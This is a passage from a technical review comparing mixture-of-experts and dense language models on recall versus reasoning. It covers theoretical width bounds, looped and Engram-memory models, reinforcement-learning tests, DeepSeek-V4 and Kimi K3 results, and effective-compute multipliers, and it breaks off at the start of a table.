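The proof treats the problem as communication between two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice knows which points connect to the source, and Bob knows which connect to the destination. A path exists if their lists overlap. By a standard result in communication theory, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case is roughly proportional to |V|, the number of points.

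Suppose a one-layer transformer could solve the problem. Alice and Bob could then use it to decide whether their lists overlap. In the attention layer, the last token collects a weighted average of vectors from the whole input. Alice can add up the part that comes from her connections and send it to Bob, who adds his own part and runs the rest of the model. With width m and H attention heads, her message contains about m × H numbers. Each takes about log N bits, where N is the length of the input. The message can't be shorter than the problem requires, so

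m × H ≥ c · |V| / log N, for some constant c.

The number of experts does not appear in this formula. Experts act only after attention has reduced the network to a single vector, and they can't restore information that the vector lacks. The bound therefore holds for any number of experts and for a dense model.

Jelassi and colleagues then show that a dense model of width |V| with one attention head is wide enough. The model gives each point its own coordinate and averages over the input. A point connected to both the source and the destination gets twice the value of a point connected to only one, so a threshold gives the answer.

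Together, these results imply that a dense model can solve a problem that an MoE model with the same total parameters cannot, if the MoE model has enough experts. A dense layer of width m has roughly m² parameters and an MoE layer with K experts has roughly K × m², so the MoE model must be narrower by a factor of √K to match the dense model's size. With 1,000 points and an input of N = 2,000 tokens, log₂ N is about 11, so the minimum width is about 1,000/11, or 91, if we ignore constants. A dense model of width 1,000 can solve the problem. An MoE model of the same total size reaches the minimum width at 121 experts and is too narrow with more. In general, the MoE model fails once the number of experts exceeds the order of (log N)².

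The proof gives the dense model no advantage over a mixture-of-experts model of equal width, which has nearly the same number of active parameters. It explains why experts can't replace width, but not Nakamura and colleagues' finding that adding experts could make reasoning worse.

The proof also covers only one layer, with a router that picks one expert. Models with many layers can combine information in stages, and a model that writes out its reasoning could check one point at a time. The bound is for the worst case, so typical networks may be easier. It depends on width times the number of heads, so a narrow model could also meet it with more heads.

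It doesn't fully explain the shortest-path experiment either. Even the narrowest models had a width of 256, and 50 is enough for the length-2 problem on those 50-point networks. Finding a whole path is harder and may need more width, but the proof doesn't show how much.

### Storing facts with few active parameters

Jelassi and colleagues prove a result about recall that favors experts. In their task, a model has to memorize n examples, each a sequence of random vectors of dimension m with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. No pattern connects the inputs to the labels, so the model has to store every example.

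To be able to fit every labeling of n examples, a dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to n. There are 2ⁿ possible labelings, and a model with W parameters of c bits each can take at most 2^(cW) different forms, so W must be at least n/c.

An MoE model has to store just as much, but it can divide the work. In the proof, the router looks at the signs of the first few numbers in the averaged input, which splits the examples almost evenly among K experts. Each expert then memorizes about n/K of them. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the model needs

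- active parameters: n/K + K × m
- total parameters: n + K × m

The term n/K is the chosen expert, and K × m is the router, which needs m parameters for every expert. For a million examples and 100 dimensions, the counts are:

| Model | Chosen expert | Router | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| MoE, 10 experts | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,001,000 |
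| MoE, 100 experts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |
| MoE, 300 experts | 3,333 | 30,000 | 33,333 | 1,030,000 |

The number of active parameters is lowest when K is √(n/m), which is 100 here. The MoE model then needs on the order of 10,000 active parameters, compared with 1,000,000 for the dense model. With more experts than that, the router grows by more than the active experts shrink.

However, the proof makes each expert wider by a factor of 8 · log⁴(m − log K), which is about 3,400 in this example if the outer logarithm is natural. A single expert would then have about 34 million parameters, far more than the dense minimum. So the theorem shows how the requirements grow with the number of examples, but it doesn't prove a saving at this size. The phone-book experiment is better evidence that trained models achieve one.

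The theorem also assumes that each fact always appears as the same input. In real text, a fact appears in many wordings, and the router has to send every wording to experts that have learned the fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested storage on more natural text by generating biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Dense GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

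They then replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 smaller experts. With one expert active, the model used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Yet the bits stored per total parameter fell by a factor of just 1.3 with 1,000 exposures and 1.5 with 100. Per active parameter, the MoE model therefore stored about 8.7 times as much as a dense model with 1,000 exposures and 7.6 times as much with 100. The results were similar with two active experts.

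Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that poor storage does not explain why MoE models do worse than dense models of the same total size. That leaves reasoning as a candidate, but these experiments didn't test it. The figures also come from text that contained only facts worth learning. When seven-eighths of the text was about people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them, a dense model's capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures. Ordinary web text may be closer to that mixture.

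MoE and dense models may also store facts differently. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much individual neurons raised the probability of correct facts at different points in training. About 1% of the MoE model's neurons accounted for more than 45% of the positive contributions, while the dense model had no comparable group of neurons. Disabling the ten most important attention heads lowered a factual recall score by less than 10% in the MoE model and by more than 50% in the dense one. However, the MoE model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens and the dense one on about 2.5 trillion, so sparsity may not be the only cause of these differences.

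### More computation without more parameters

If recall depends on storage and reasoning on computation, a model with extra computation but no extra parameters should show the opposite pattern to an MoE model. Looped models offer a way to check this because they run the same layers several times for each token, which makes them deeper without adding parameters.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, began by testing looping, or reusing the same layers, on artificial problems. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer model got no sums right when it used its layer once and 99.6% right when it used it 12 times. A model with 12 separate layers got 100% right. The task evidently requires many steps but few distinct parameters.

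They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The baseline had 24 layers and about 1 billion parameters. The looped models below also ran 24 layers per token, so they used the same training compute.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Closed-book questions | Questions about a passage | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
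| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The 12-layer looped model had worse perplexity than the baseline and recalled fewer facts, but it did better on math word problems and "reasoning primitives", which are small artificial tasks such as following a chain of variable assignments. Looping closed 37% of the gap between the 12-layer and 24-layer models on closed-book questions, and more than closed it on the two reasoning categories.

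Looping doesn't change width, so width can't explain this result. The result is evidence that reasoning needs depth, or more generally computation per token. Looping increases both, so we can't tell from this result which one matters.

Saunshi and colleagues also compared models at equal pretraining loss, using checkpoints from throughout training. A looped model and a model that ran the same layers once did about equally well on closed-book questions, but the looped model did better on math word problems and on questions about a passage. This agrees with Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of MoE models at equal loss.

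The math result is less secure than it looks from the 34.3, because only one of the five looped designs clearly beat the baseline on word problems. A variant that looped only its middle layers, with the same parameter count and compute, scored 28.3, slightly below the baseline. The gains on the reasoning primitives were much more consistent, but those tasks are further from ordinary use.

Looping looks like a poor use of compute if we measure progress by loss. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 dense models, some of them looped, and fitted a scaling law in which running a block r times multiplies its effective parameter count by r^0.46. Running a block four times therefore takes four times as much compute but multiplies its effective parameter count by only about 1.9. By their estimate, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops reaches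 the loss of an ordinary 580-million-parameter model but takes as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter one.

That looped model has a loss-matched compute multiplier of only about 0.58 at equal training tokens. Yet Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models had higher loss and weaker factual knowledge than ordinary models but matched or beat them on reasoning. So loss-matched effective compute can understate how well looped models reason, whereas the worry with MoE models is that it overstates their reasoning.

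*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, they matched models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. The paper traces this advantage to better use of knowledge, not to a greater capacity for storing it. However, looping multiplies the compute needed for each training token, so a comparison by parameter count overstates the models' advantage.

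Developers can also combine loops with experts. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that each extra pass helped less than the one before, but the gains lasted for more passes in models with more experts. They suggest the gains last longer because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. At equal training compute, their looped MoE model with 1.3 billion total and 0.3 billion active parameters matched an ordinary MoE model about twice its size on reasoning tests, though it needed more computation to run.

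Looping may not have to raise the loss. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), MoE models with up to five loops reached a lower loss at equal training FLOPs. Experts and loops therefore seem to complement each other, and stored parameters may improve reasoning more when a model has enough steps to use them.

A cleaner test would keep the number of layers a model runs fixed and vary only how many it stores. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would allow this. Its router picks whole layers from a shared library, so the model resembles a looped model when the library is small and an MoE model when it is large. On general web text, it was competitive with looped, dense and MoE models. Measuring recall and reasoning separately as the library grows would show how much each depends on storage.

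### Small errors and final answers

Loss and reasoning could also diverge because loss measures one prediction at a time, while a reasoning problem may depend on a whole chain of steps. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of whether a model should use the same expert in several layers or steps. Sharing gives the expert more data to learn from, but it forces one function to do several jobs.

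They construct a case in which sharing makes individual steps more accurate but the final answer less accurate. The three steps have true values of 0.5, −1 and 0.5. Later steps transform the results of earlier ones, so the final output is the first value minus twice the second plus the third. The correct answer is 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.

With separate experts, each estimate has an average squared error of 1. The errors are independent, so the final output's average squared error is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. A shared expert uses the average of the three estimates for every step. This reduces the random part of the squared error to 1/3 but adds a systematic part that averages 1/2, because the true values differ. The average squared error per step therefore falls from 1 to 5/6. But three identical values always cancel out in the final formula, so the output is 0 instead of 3, and its squared error rises from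 6 to 9.

The example shows that lower average error doesn't guarantee a better final answer. It is only weak evidence about how MoE models compare with dense ones, because ordinary MoE models have separate experts in each layer. It applies more directly to looped MoE models, which reuse experts on every pass and have so far done well at reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained transformers on small symbolic tasks, sharing improved single steps, but they could not establish any gain in final answers. They produced the full reversal only in a separate controlled experiment.

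### Lookup memory that improves reasoning

The strongest challenge to a simple split between storage and reasoning comes from DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It describes Engram, a large table of stored vectors. At two of its 30 layers, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up entries in the table. A small gate compares the entries with the context and reduces their influence if they don't fit. The model then adds the result to its internal state. Retrieval takes very little computation, however large the table is.

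The main comparison is between a mixture-of-experts model with 72 routed experts per layer and an Engram model with 55, which uses the freed 5.7 billion parameters for its table. Both have 26.7 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active parameters. The comparison also includes a dense model with the same active count and a larger Engram model with a bigger table. All four were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

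| Test | Dense, 4.1B total | MoE, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
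| MATH (mathematics) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Replacing some experts with memory raised BBH by 5.0 points but TriviaQA by only 1.9 and PopQA by 0.2. (The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0.) Not all of these differences are reliable, because the 2.2-point gain on GSM8K is only slightly larger than its standard error and HumanEval has far fewer problems. The BBH gain is less likely to be due to chance.

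The storage explanation predicts the small gains on facts, because total parameters did not change. The gains in reasoning are surprising. If reasoning depended only on how much computation each token gets, moving parameters from experts to a table should not have improved it.

The comparison with a dense model also counts against the simple account. With equal active parameters and training tokens, the MoE model scored 22.9 points higher than the dense model on GSM8K and 15.8 points higher on TriviaQA, so experts helped mathematics at least as much as recall. This shows that a well-trained MoE model can reason far better than a dense model with the same active parameters. It doesn't contradict the decline that Nakamura and colleagues found at high expert counts, because Cheng and colleagues tested only one ordinary MoE model.

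When the table was enlarged, GSM8K and BBH scores rose again, MATH stayed flat and HumanEval fell. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger model needed more training. The table also can't fully replace experts. At two smaller compute budgets, loss was lowest when about 75 to 80% of the inactive parameters went to experts and the rest to the table.

The Engram paper attributes the gains to lookup freeing layers for other work. An ordinary transformer may need about six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, because it has to combine the words gradually. A table can supply much of that information early. Consistent with this, the internal state at layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to the state at about layer 12 of the MoE model. If the explanation is right, memory helps reasoning in the same way as extra depth, which fits the results from looped models.

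But they measured that similarity at the last word of named people, places and other entities, where a lookup table should help most, so the result doesn't show that the model gains seven layers of useful depth on an arithmetic problem.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the trained model. The model kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, but 93% on a reading comprehension test. Much of its factual knowledge was therefore stored in the table. The experiment is uninformative about reasoning, because removing a part the model trained with can disrupt it in other ways, which is why they focused on facts and reading.

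A comparison at equal pretraining loss adds to the evidence that architecture affects performance beyond its effect on loss. An Engram checkpoint and the finished MoE model had the same loss, and both were then trained further on long documents. The Engram model scored 87.2 on a test of following variable assignments through a long text, while the MoE model scored 77.0. On a test of finding several requested items in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0 and the MoE model 84.2. The models had the same total and active parameter counts, so the difference can't be due to either count.

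## Do longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and scale close the gap?

Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning make sparse models better at mathematics, but in the most direct test so far, scores still fell as the number of experts grew. The evidence from large models is more encouraging, since some of the strongest open models use only about 2% of their experts on each token and still solve most of the problems in student mathematics competitions.

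Most of the studies described so far tested small base models, which have only gone through pretraining. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and let the model write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. If these steps remove the gap, a weakness in small base models may not matter much.

### More attempts and reinforcement learning

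Nakamura and colleagues first had each model write 128 solutions to every GSM8K problem, with up to 1,024 tokens per solution, and scored the model's most common final answer. Such majority voting tends to help because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones often reach different answers. Scores improved, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the number of experts increased.

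As the models voted over more solutions, the decline gradually eased with eight experts active per token (k = 8) but got steeper with two. The researchers could not find a pattern that held across all models.

Voting can widen the gap between two models because a model scores only if the right answer is its most common one. Suppose one model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time. Over 128 attempts, the right answer almost always wins. If another model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer wins about 95% of the time. Voting therefore turns a gap of 20 percentage points on single attempts into one of about 95 points. This may have happened at k = 2, though the study doesn't report how often each model's most common answer was right.

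Nakamura and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) for reinforcement learning. In their setup, the model writes five solutions to each problem, and a program checks them. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. They trained on the GSM8K training set for 105 steps. Scores rose, but the inverted U remained, as it did when they trained on problems from MATH instead.

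In the models pretrained without most GSM8K-style problems, however, the trends changed after reinforcement learning, although the decline still persisted with voting. The claim that the decline persists after reinforcement learning is therefore less secure than the same claim about voting. The researchers leave the reason for the change open. Grading may have played a part, because the checking program was built to run code in the style of two synthetic datasets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-1, and the researchers had removed material from both. Models that had never seen those formats may have earned fewer rewards for correct reasoning.

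The researchers also tried raising k after training, so that the model used more experts only when answering. They tested this on the model with a width of 2,048, 128 experts and a k of 2. Doubling k sometimes improved single attempts, but the original setting did best with voting. So a developer can't repair a very sparse model just by switching on more of its experts after training. This doesn't show that extra computation per token is useless, because the model had never learned to combine the additional experts' outputs.

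These tests are very different from how developers train reasoning models today. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves little room for a model to try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and 105 steps is a short reinforcement learning run. The 128 solutions are independent, so none can build on another. The results show that voting and brief reinforcement learning don't remove the decline in small models, but they provide little evidence about long reasoning.

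### Longer answers from one sparse model

Abnar and colleagues tested the effect of longer written reasoning more directly. They suspected that sparser models are worse at reading comprehension because these models do too little computation when answering. If so, writing more steps might make up the difference.

The researchers compared dense Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with one sparse Qwen1.5 model on GSM8K. Instructions about length had little effect on how much the models wrote, so the researchers controlled length through the ten worked examples in the prompt. They used Llama 3.1 70B to rewrite the example solutions in about 5 to 100 words. Longer examples led to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.88.

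Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as answers got longer. The largest dense model went from about 20% to 70%, and the smallest from 1% to 5%. The sparse model gained more accuracy per extra word than expected for a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

The comparison includes only one sparse model, so the result could be due to a peculiarity of its training. A simpler explanation is that a sparse model usually performs like a dense model somewhat larger than its active parameter count, and larger dense models gained more per word than smaller ones. A sparse model would then gain more per word even if written reasoning had no special benefit for sparse models. Comparing the sparse model with a dense model that got the same score on short answers would separate these explanations.

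We also can't tell from this experiment whether longer answers close a gap between sparse and dense models that predict text equally well, which was the question that prompted it. The experiment used mathematics instead of reading comprehension, and it didn't match the models on pretraining loss.

### Models with equal resources

Giving sparse and dense models equal resources is another way to test whether the gap is real. Unlike Jelassi and colleagues, Li and colleagues matched training compute as well as total parameters, and in some runs also the amount of unique text. They first searched for a good MoE design and also tuned the shape of the dense models, so that a poor design would not skew the comparison.

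At both 2 and 7 billion total parameters, the MoE models predicted text best when about 20% of their parameters were active. The best 2-billion-parameter MoE model's prediction error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model with the same total size and compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model of the same size with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a loss-matched multiplier of about 1.4. This is much lower than the multipliers from comparisons in which the MoE model has many more total parameters than the dense model.

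The 20% active share includes attention and a "shared expert" that processes every token, so the share of other experts active for each token is smaller. One of the 2-billion-parameter models near this optimum used 6 of its 84 other experts for each token, leaving 93% of them idle.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter models on example answers and tested them on 16 benchmarks, with some of the results below. The dense model used about 1.9 times as much pretraining compute as the MoE models. The last column is for an MoE model trained repeatedly on a smaller body of text.

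| Test | Dense, 1.9 times the compute | MoE, new text | MoE, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 32.3 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 36.0 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| GAOKAO-Math24 (mathematics) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 22.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

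With new text, the MoE model beat the dense model on 12 of the 16 tests, including both mathematics tests, using about half the compute. A well-designed MoE model can therefore match or beat a dense model of the same total size at reasoning if it can train on several times as much text. With repeated text, the MoE model won only four tests and tied on one. But the dense model still had more compute, so the table doesn't show which would win with fully equal resources. The main evidence for the MoE model with equal resources is its lower prediction error.

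The paper also concludes that repeating text hurts knowledge but has little effect on reasoning. After fine-tuning, the reasoning result depends heavily on MuSR, where the score rose by 13 points. Scores fell on the other two reasoning tests, DROP and LiveBench, and on both mathematics tests.

The results at other levels of sparsity look more like the earlier split between recall and reasoning. When less than 20% of the parameters were active, the MoE models were worse than the dense model in every category before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they overtook it on knowledge but remained clearly behind in mathematics. A shortage of training text is unlikely to explain this, because the models of this size were trained on 20 to 93 tokens per total parameter, and the sparsest ones had the most. The mathematics gap therefore fits the view that reasoning needs computation on each token, although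 the dense model's extra training compute may also have contributed.

### Current sparse models

The largest open models are far sparser than the best designs in that study. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes April preview versions of two of them. DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro in August, according to SemiAnalysis. A larger open model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. The K3 figures come from the announcement by Kimi (2026) and from the model card, which gives the active parameter count.

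| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts chosen per token | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 98.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 98.2% |

(The two DeepSeek models also have one shared expert in each layer, which the sparsity figures leave out.)

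With its longest reasoning, V4-Pro scored 95.2% on problems from the February 2026 HMMT, a difficult student mathematics competition. Its estimated rating on the programming contest site Codeforces was 3,206, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3,168. In a setup that used more compute and combined ordinary written reasoning with computer-checked proofs, DeepSeek-V4 scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition. DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning still trailed the best closed models by three to six months.

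Kimi likewise places K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models it tested, but ahead of the rest. In one test, K3 had up to 24 hours to speed up low-level programs for graphics processors and performed about as well as Claude Fable 5. All of K3's published results use maximum reasoning effort.

Highly sparse models can reason well. This is consistent with the decline that Nakamura and colleagues found, because that decline appeared in models trained on fewer tokens per parameter than the large models were. In that study, mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, and the widest model with 128 experts had only about 2. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter, and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, or about 113.

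The large models also have much more of the other resources that might limit reasoning. V4-Pro has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, while the models in the smaller study usually have 16 layers and a width of at most 2,048. V4-Pro also has about seven times as many active parameters as the largest of those models. Abnar and colleagues suggested that any weakness caused by too little computation per token might shrink at larger training budgets, because the best number of active parameters grows with the budget. The DeepSeek and Kimi models are consistent with that suggestion.

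They can't confirm it, because none of them has a dense twin, a dense model with the same data and training. Training a 49-billion-parameter dense model on V4-Pro's text and then putting it through the same reinforcement learning would show how much the extra experts contribute to recall and to reasoning. This would take roughly as much pretraining compute as V4-Pro, about 10²⁵ FLOPs. A dense twin with 1.6 trillion parameters would take about 33 times as much. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether strong reasoning scores come from the experts, the data, the reinforcement learning or the amount of compute.

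Developers' efficiency figures don't separate these causes either. Kimi reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure combines the effects of greater sparsity, new attention methods, better training and better data. Kimi also doesn't state which measure it used, so the figure could refer to loss, test scores or some mixture.

### What changes with reasoning effort

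The two DeepSeek models have similar designs and went through similar training. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4-Flash and 3.8 times as many active parameters, and it took about 3.9 times as much compute to pretrain. Both have three modes. In Non-think mode, the model answers without a separate reasoning phase. High mode lets it reason first, and Max mode lets it reason for longer. DeepSeek created the modes by penalizing long outputs to different degrees during reinforcement learning.

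| Test | Flash, Non-think | Flash, High | Flash, Max | Pro, Non-think | Pro, High | Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 41.9 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 35.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Apex Shortlist (harder mathematics) | 9.3 | 72.1 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
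| Terminal Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 49.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Flash at Max did about as well as Pro at High on all three mathematics tests, and slightly better on LiveCodeBench. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks short factual questions, it was still 12 points behind Pro at High and 24 behind Pro at Max. DeepSeek expected this, since a model with more parameters can retain more knowledge from pretraining.

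We would expect this if recall depends mainly on stored parameters and reasoning mainly on computation. A model that writes out its reasoning runs all its layers again for every new token and can use what it wrote earlier. Like looping, this adds steps of computation without adding parameters, so it can't supply a fact the model never stored.

The split is not complete. Longer reasoning raised the SimpleQA-Verified score by 11 points for Flash and 13 for Pro, perhaps because it lets a model check several partly recalled answers against each other. Pro also stayed well ahead on Terminal Bench, where models complete tasks on a computer, and DeepSeek notes that Flash trails on the more difficult such tasks. On HMMT, scores near 95% leave little room for a gap. DeepSeek also gave Pro at Max a special mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof.

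Some of the difference existed before any reasoning training. Pro's base model beat Flash's by 25 points on SimpleQA-Verified, but by only 7 on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. Parameter count can't fully explain recall, though, because the base model of DeepSeek's previous release, V3.2, has more than twice as many parameters as Flash's but scored lower on SimpleQA-Verified, 28.3 against 30.1. DeepSeek credits better data and training as well as the new architecture.

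### Cheaper tokens, but more of them

Sparse models suit long reasoning because each token they write is cheap. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so for an answer of T tokens,

compute per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × T.

V4-Pro uses about 98 billion operations per token and V4-Flash about 26 billion, so Flash can write about 3.8 tokens with the compute Pro uses for one. If Flash at Max reaches the same mathematics score as Pro at High with less than 3.8 times as many tokens, it uses less compute.

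The formula leaves out the cost of attending to earlier text, which grows as the answer gets longer. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, and Flash needs 10%. At that length, Pro therefore needs only about 2.7 times as many operations per token as Flash. Long answers also take time because a model writes tokens one after another, whereas it can produce the 128 solutions for a majority vote in parallel.

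The idle experts also take up memory. Kimi K3 stores its weights at about four bits each, so its 2.8 trillion parameters occupy roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Kimi recommends running it on systems with at least 64 accelerator chips. Such a model is economical only if many users share it.

This makes reasoning scores harder to convert into effective compute. On HMMT, Flash went from 40.8% to 94.8% without any change to its pretraining. A score at maximum effort depends on both how the model was trained and how much computation it does while answering. A task-matched multiplier for reasoning therefore needs a fixed budget for answering, and its value depends on whether that budget is set in tokens or in operations. A sparse model does less computation than a dense model with more active parameters when both get the same number of tokens, but it can write a longer answer when both get the same number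 of operations.

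## How much effective compute does one sparse model have on different yardsticks?

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has an effective compute of about 2 to 10 times its actual training compute, depending on the test. The figure is near 5 on most tests. It is lowest on competition mathematics, but other reasoning tests give values close to those from knowledge tests. The figures also change if we compare the model with older dense models, and mathematics then gives a higher value than general knowledge.

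### Five yardsticks in an early study

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, measured the compute savings from experts in several ways on the same set of models. They trained four MoE models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion total parameters and dense models with 125 million to 13 billion, all on 300 billion tokens. Every second layer of the MoE models had 512 experts, two of which processed each token.

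They had dense models at only a few sizes, so to calculate multipliers they estimated the values in between on a logarithmic scale:

log c(t) = log c_lo + r · (log c_hi − log c_lo), where r = (t − t_lo)/(t_hi − t_lo)

Here t is the result to match, t_lo and t_hi are the nearest dense results below and above it, and c_lo and c_hi are the compute those two dense models took.

On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, the MoE models matched dense models trained with 8 to 16 times as much compute. On the Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text including scientific papers, code and film subtitles, the multiplier was only 2 to 4. The advantage almost disappeared on the Pile's set of mathematics questions, where the largest MoE model had a perplexity of 7.63 and its dense counterpart 7.66. So even when models are matched on loss, a single model's compute multiplier can vary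 several-fold with the text.

The researchers also tested the models on six multiple-choice tasks with no examples in the prompt ("zero-shot") and found compute savings of almost 4 times at the smaller budgets. For prompts with examples ("few-shot"), they published scores but no multiplier. The table below applies their formula to their average scores. A "less than" sign means the MoE model scored below the smallest dense model, and a "more than" sign means it scored above the largest.

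| Yardstick | 15B MoE | 52B MoE | 207B MoE | 1.1T MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | 0.43 | 1.30 | 4.53 | 22.27 |
| Zero-shot, six tasks | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 | More than 1.5 |
| Zero-shot, three of those tasks | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Few-shot, the same three tasks | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned, eight tasks | Less than 0.8 | Less than 0.3 | Less than 0.1 | Not tested |

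On the same three tasks, putting examples in the prompt lowers the multiplier at every size, because the dense models gain more from the examples. The largest MoE model beat the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model it was paired with, 70.1 to 69.3, but it took 30% more compute to train, and the advantage disappears at equal compute.

The fine-tuning figures probably reflect a poor recipe. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned the MoE models the same way as the dense ones, and the 207-billion-parameter model's HellaSwag score fell from 70.5% to 42.2% after fine-tuning. Too little effective compute wouldn't cause a drop that large. Later work on fine-tuning sparse models, described above, largely fixed this problem.

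The decline in savings from left to right may also come from a shortage of training data. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest MoE model had about 20 tokens per total parameter and the largest had 0.3. Because the larger models also had less training data per parameter, the table is weak evidence that experts become less useful at scale.

### A current model, test by test

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) allows a cleaner version of this exercise. It gives scores on 15 benchmarks for six dense base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The MoE model's router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, so its sparsity is about 94%.

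All these models trained on the same 36 trillion tokens in the same three stages. The developers also predicted the best learning rate and batch size for each model separately, which many of the smaller studies did not do. The base models are the right ones to compare because the smaller Qwen3 models later learned from the outputs of larger ones, which would make the effect of the architecture harder to isolate.

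With the number of tokens equal, the ratio of training compute is just the ratio of active parameters. On MMLU, for example, the MoE model scored 81.38. The 14-billion dense model scored 81.05 and the 32-billion one 83.61, so the MoE model is 13% of the way from one to the other. On a logarithmic scale that corresponds to a dense model of

14 × (32/14)^0.129 ≈ 15.6 billion parameters,

and 15.6/3 gives a multiplier of 5.2. The same calculation for every benchmark gives:

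| Test | Mainly requires | MoE score | Equal dense size (billions) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
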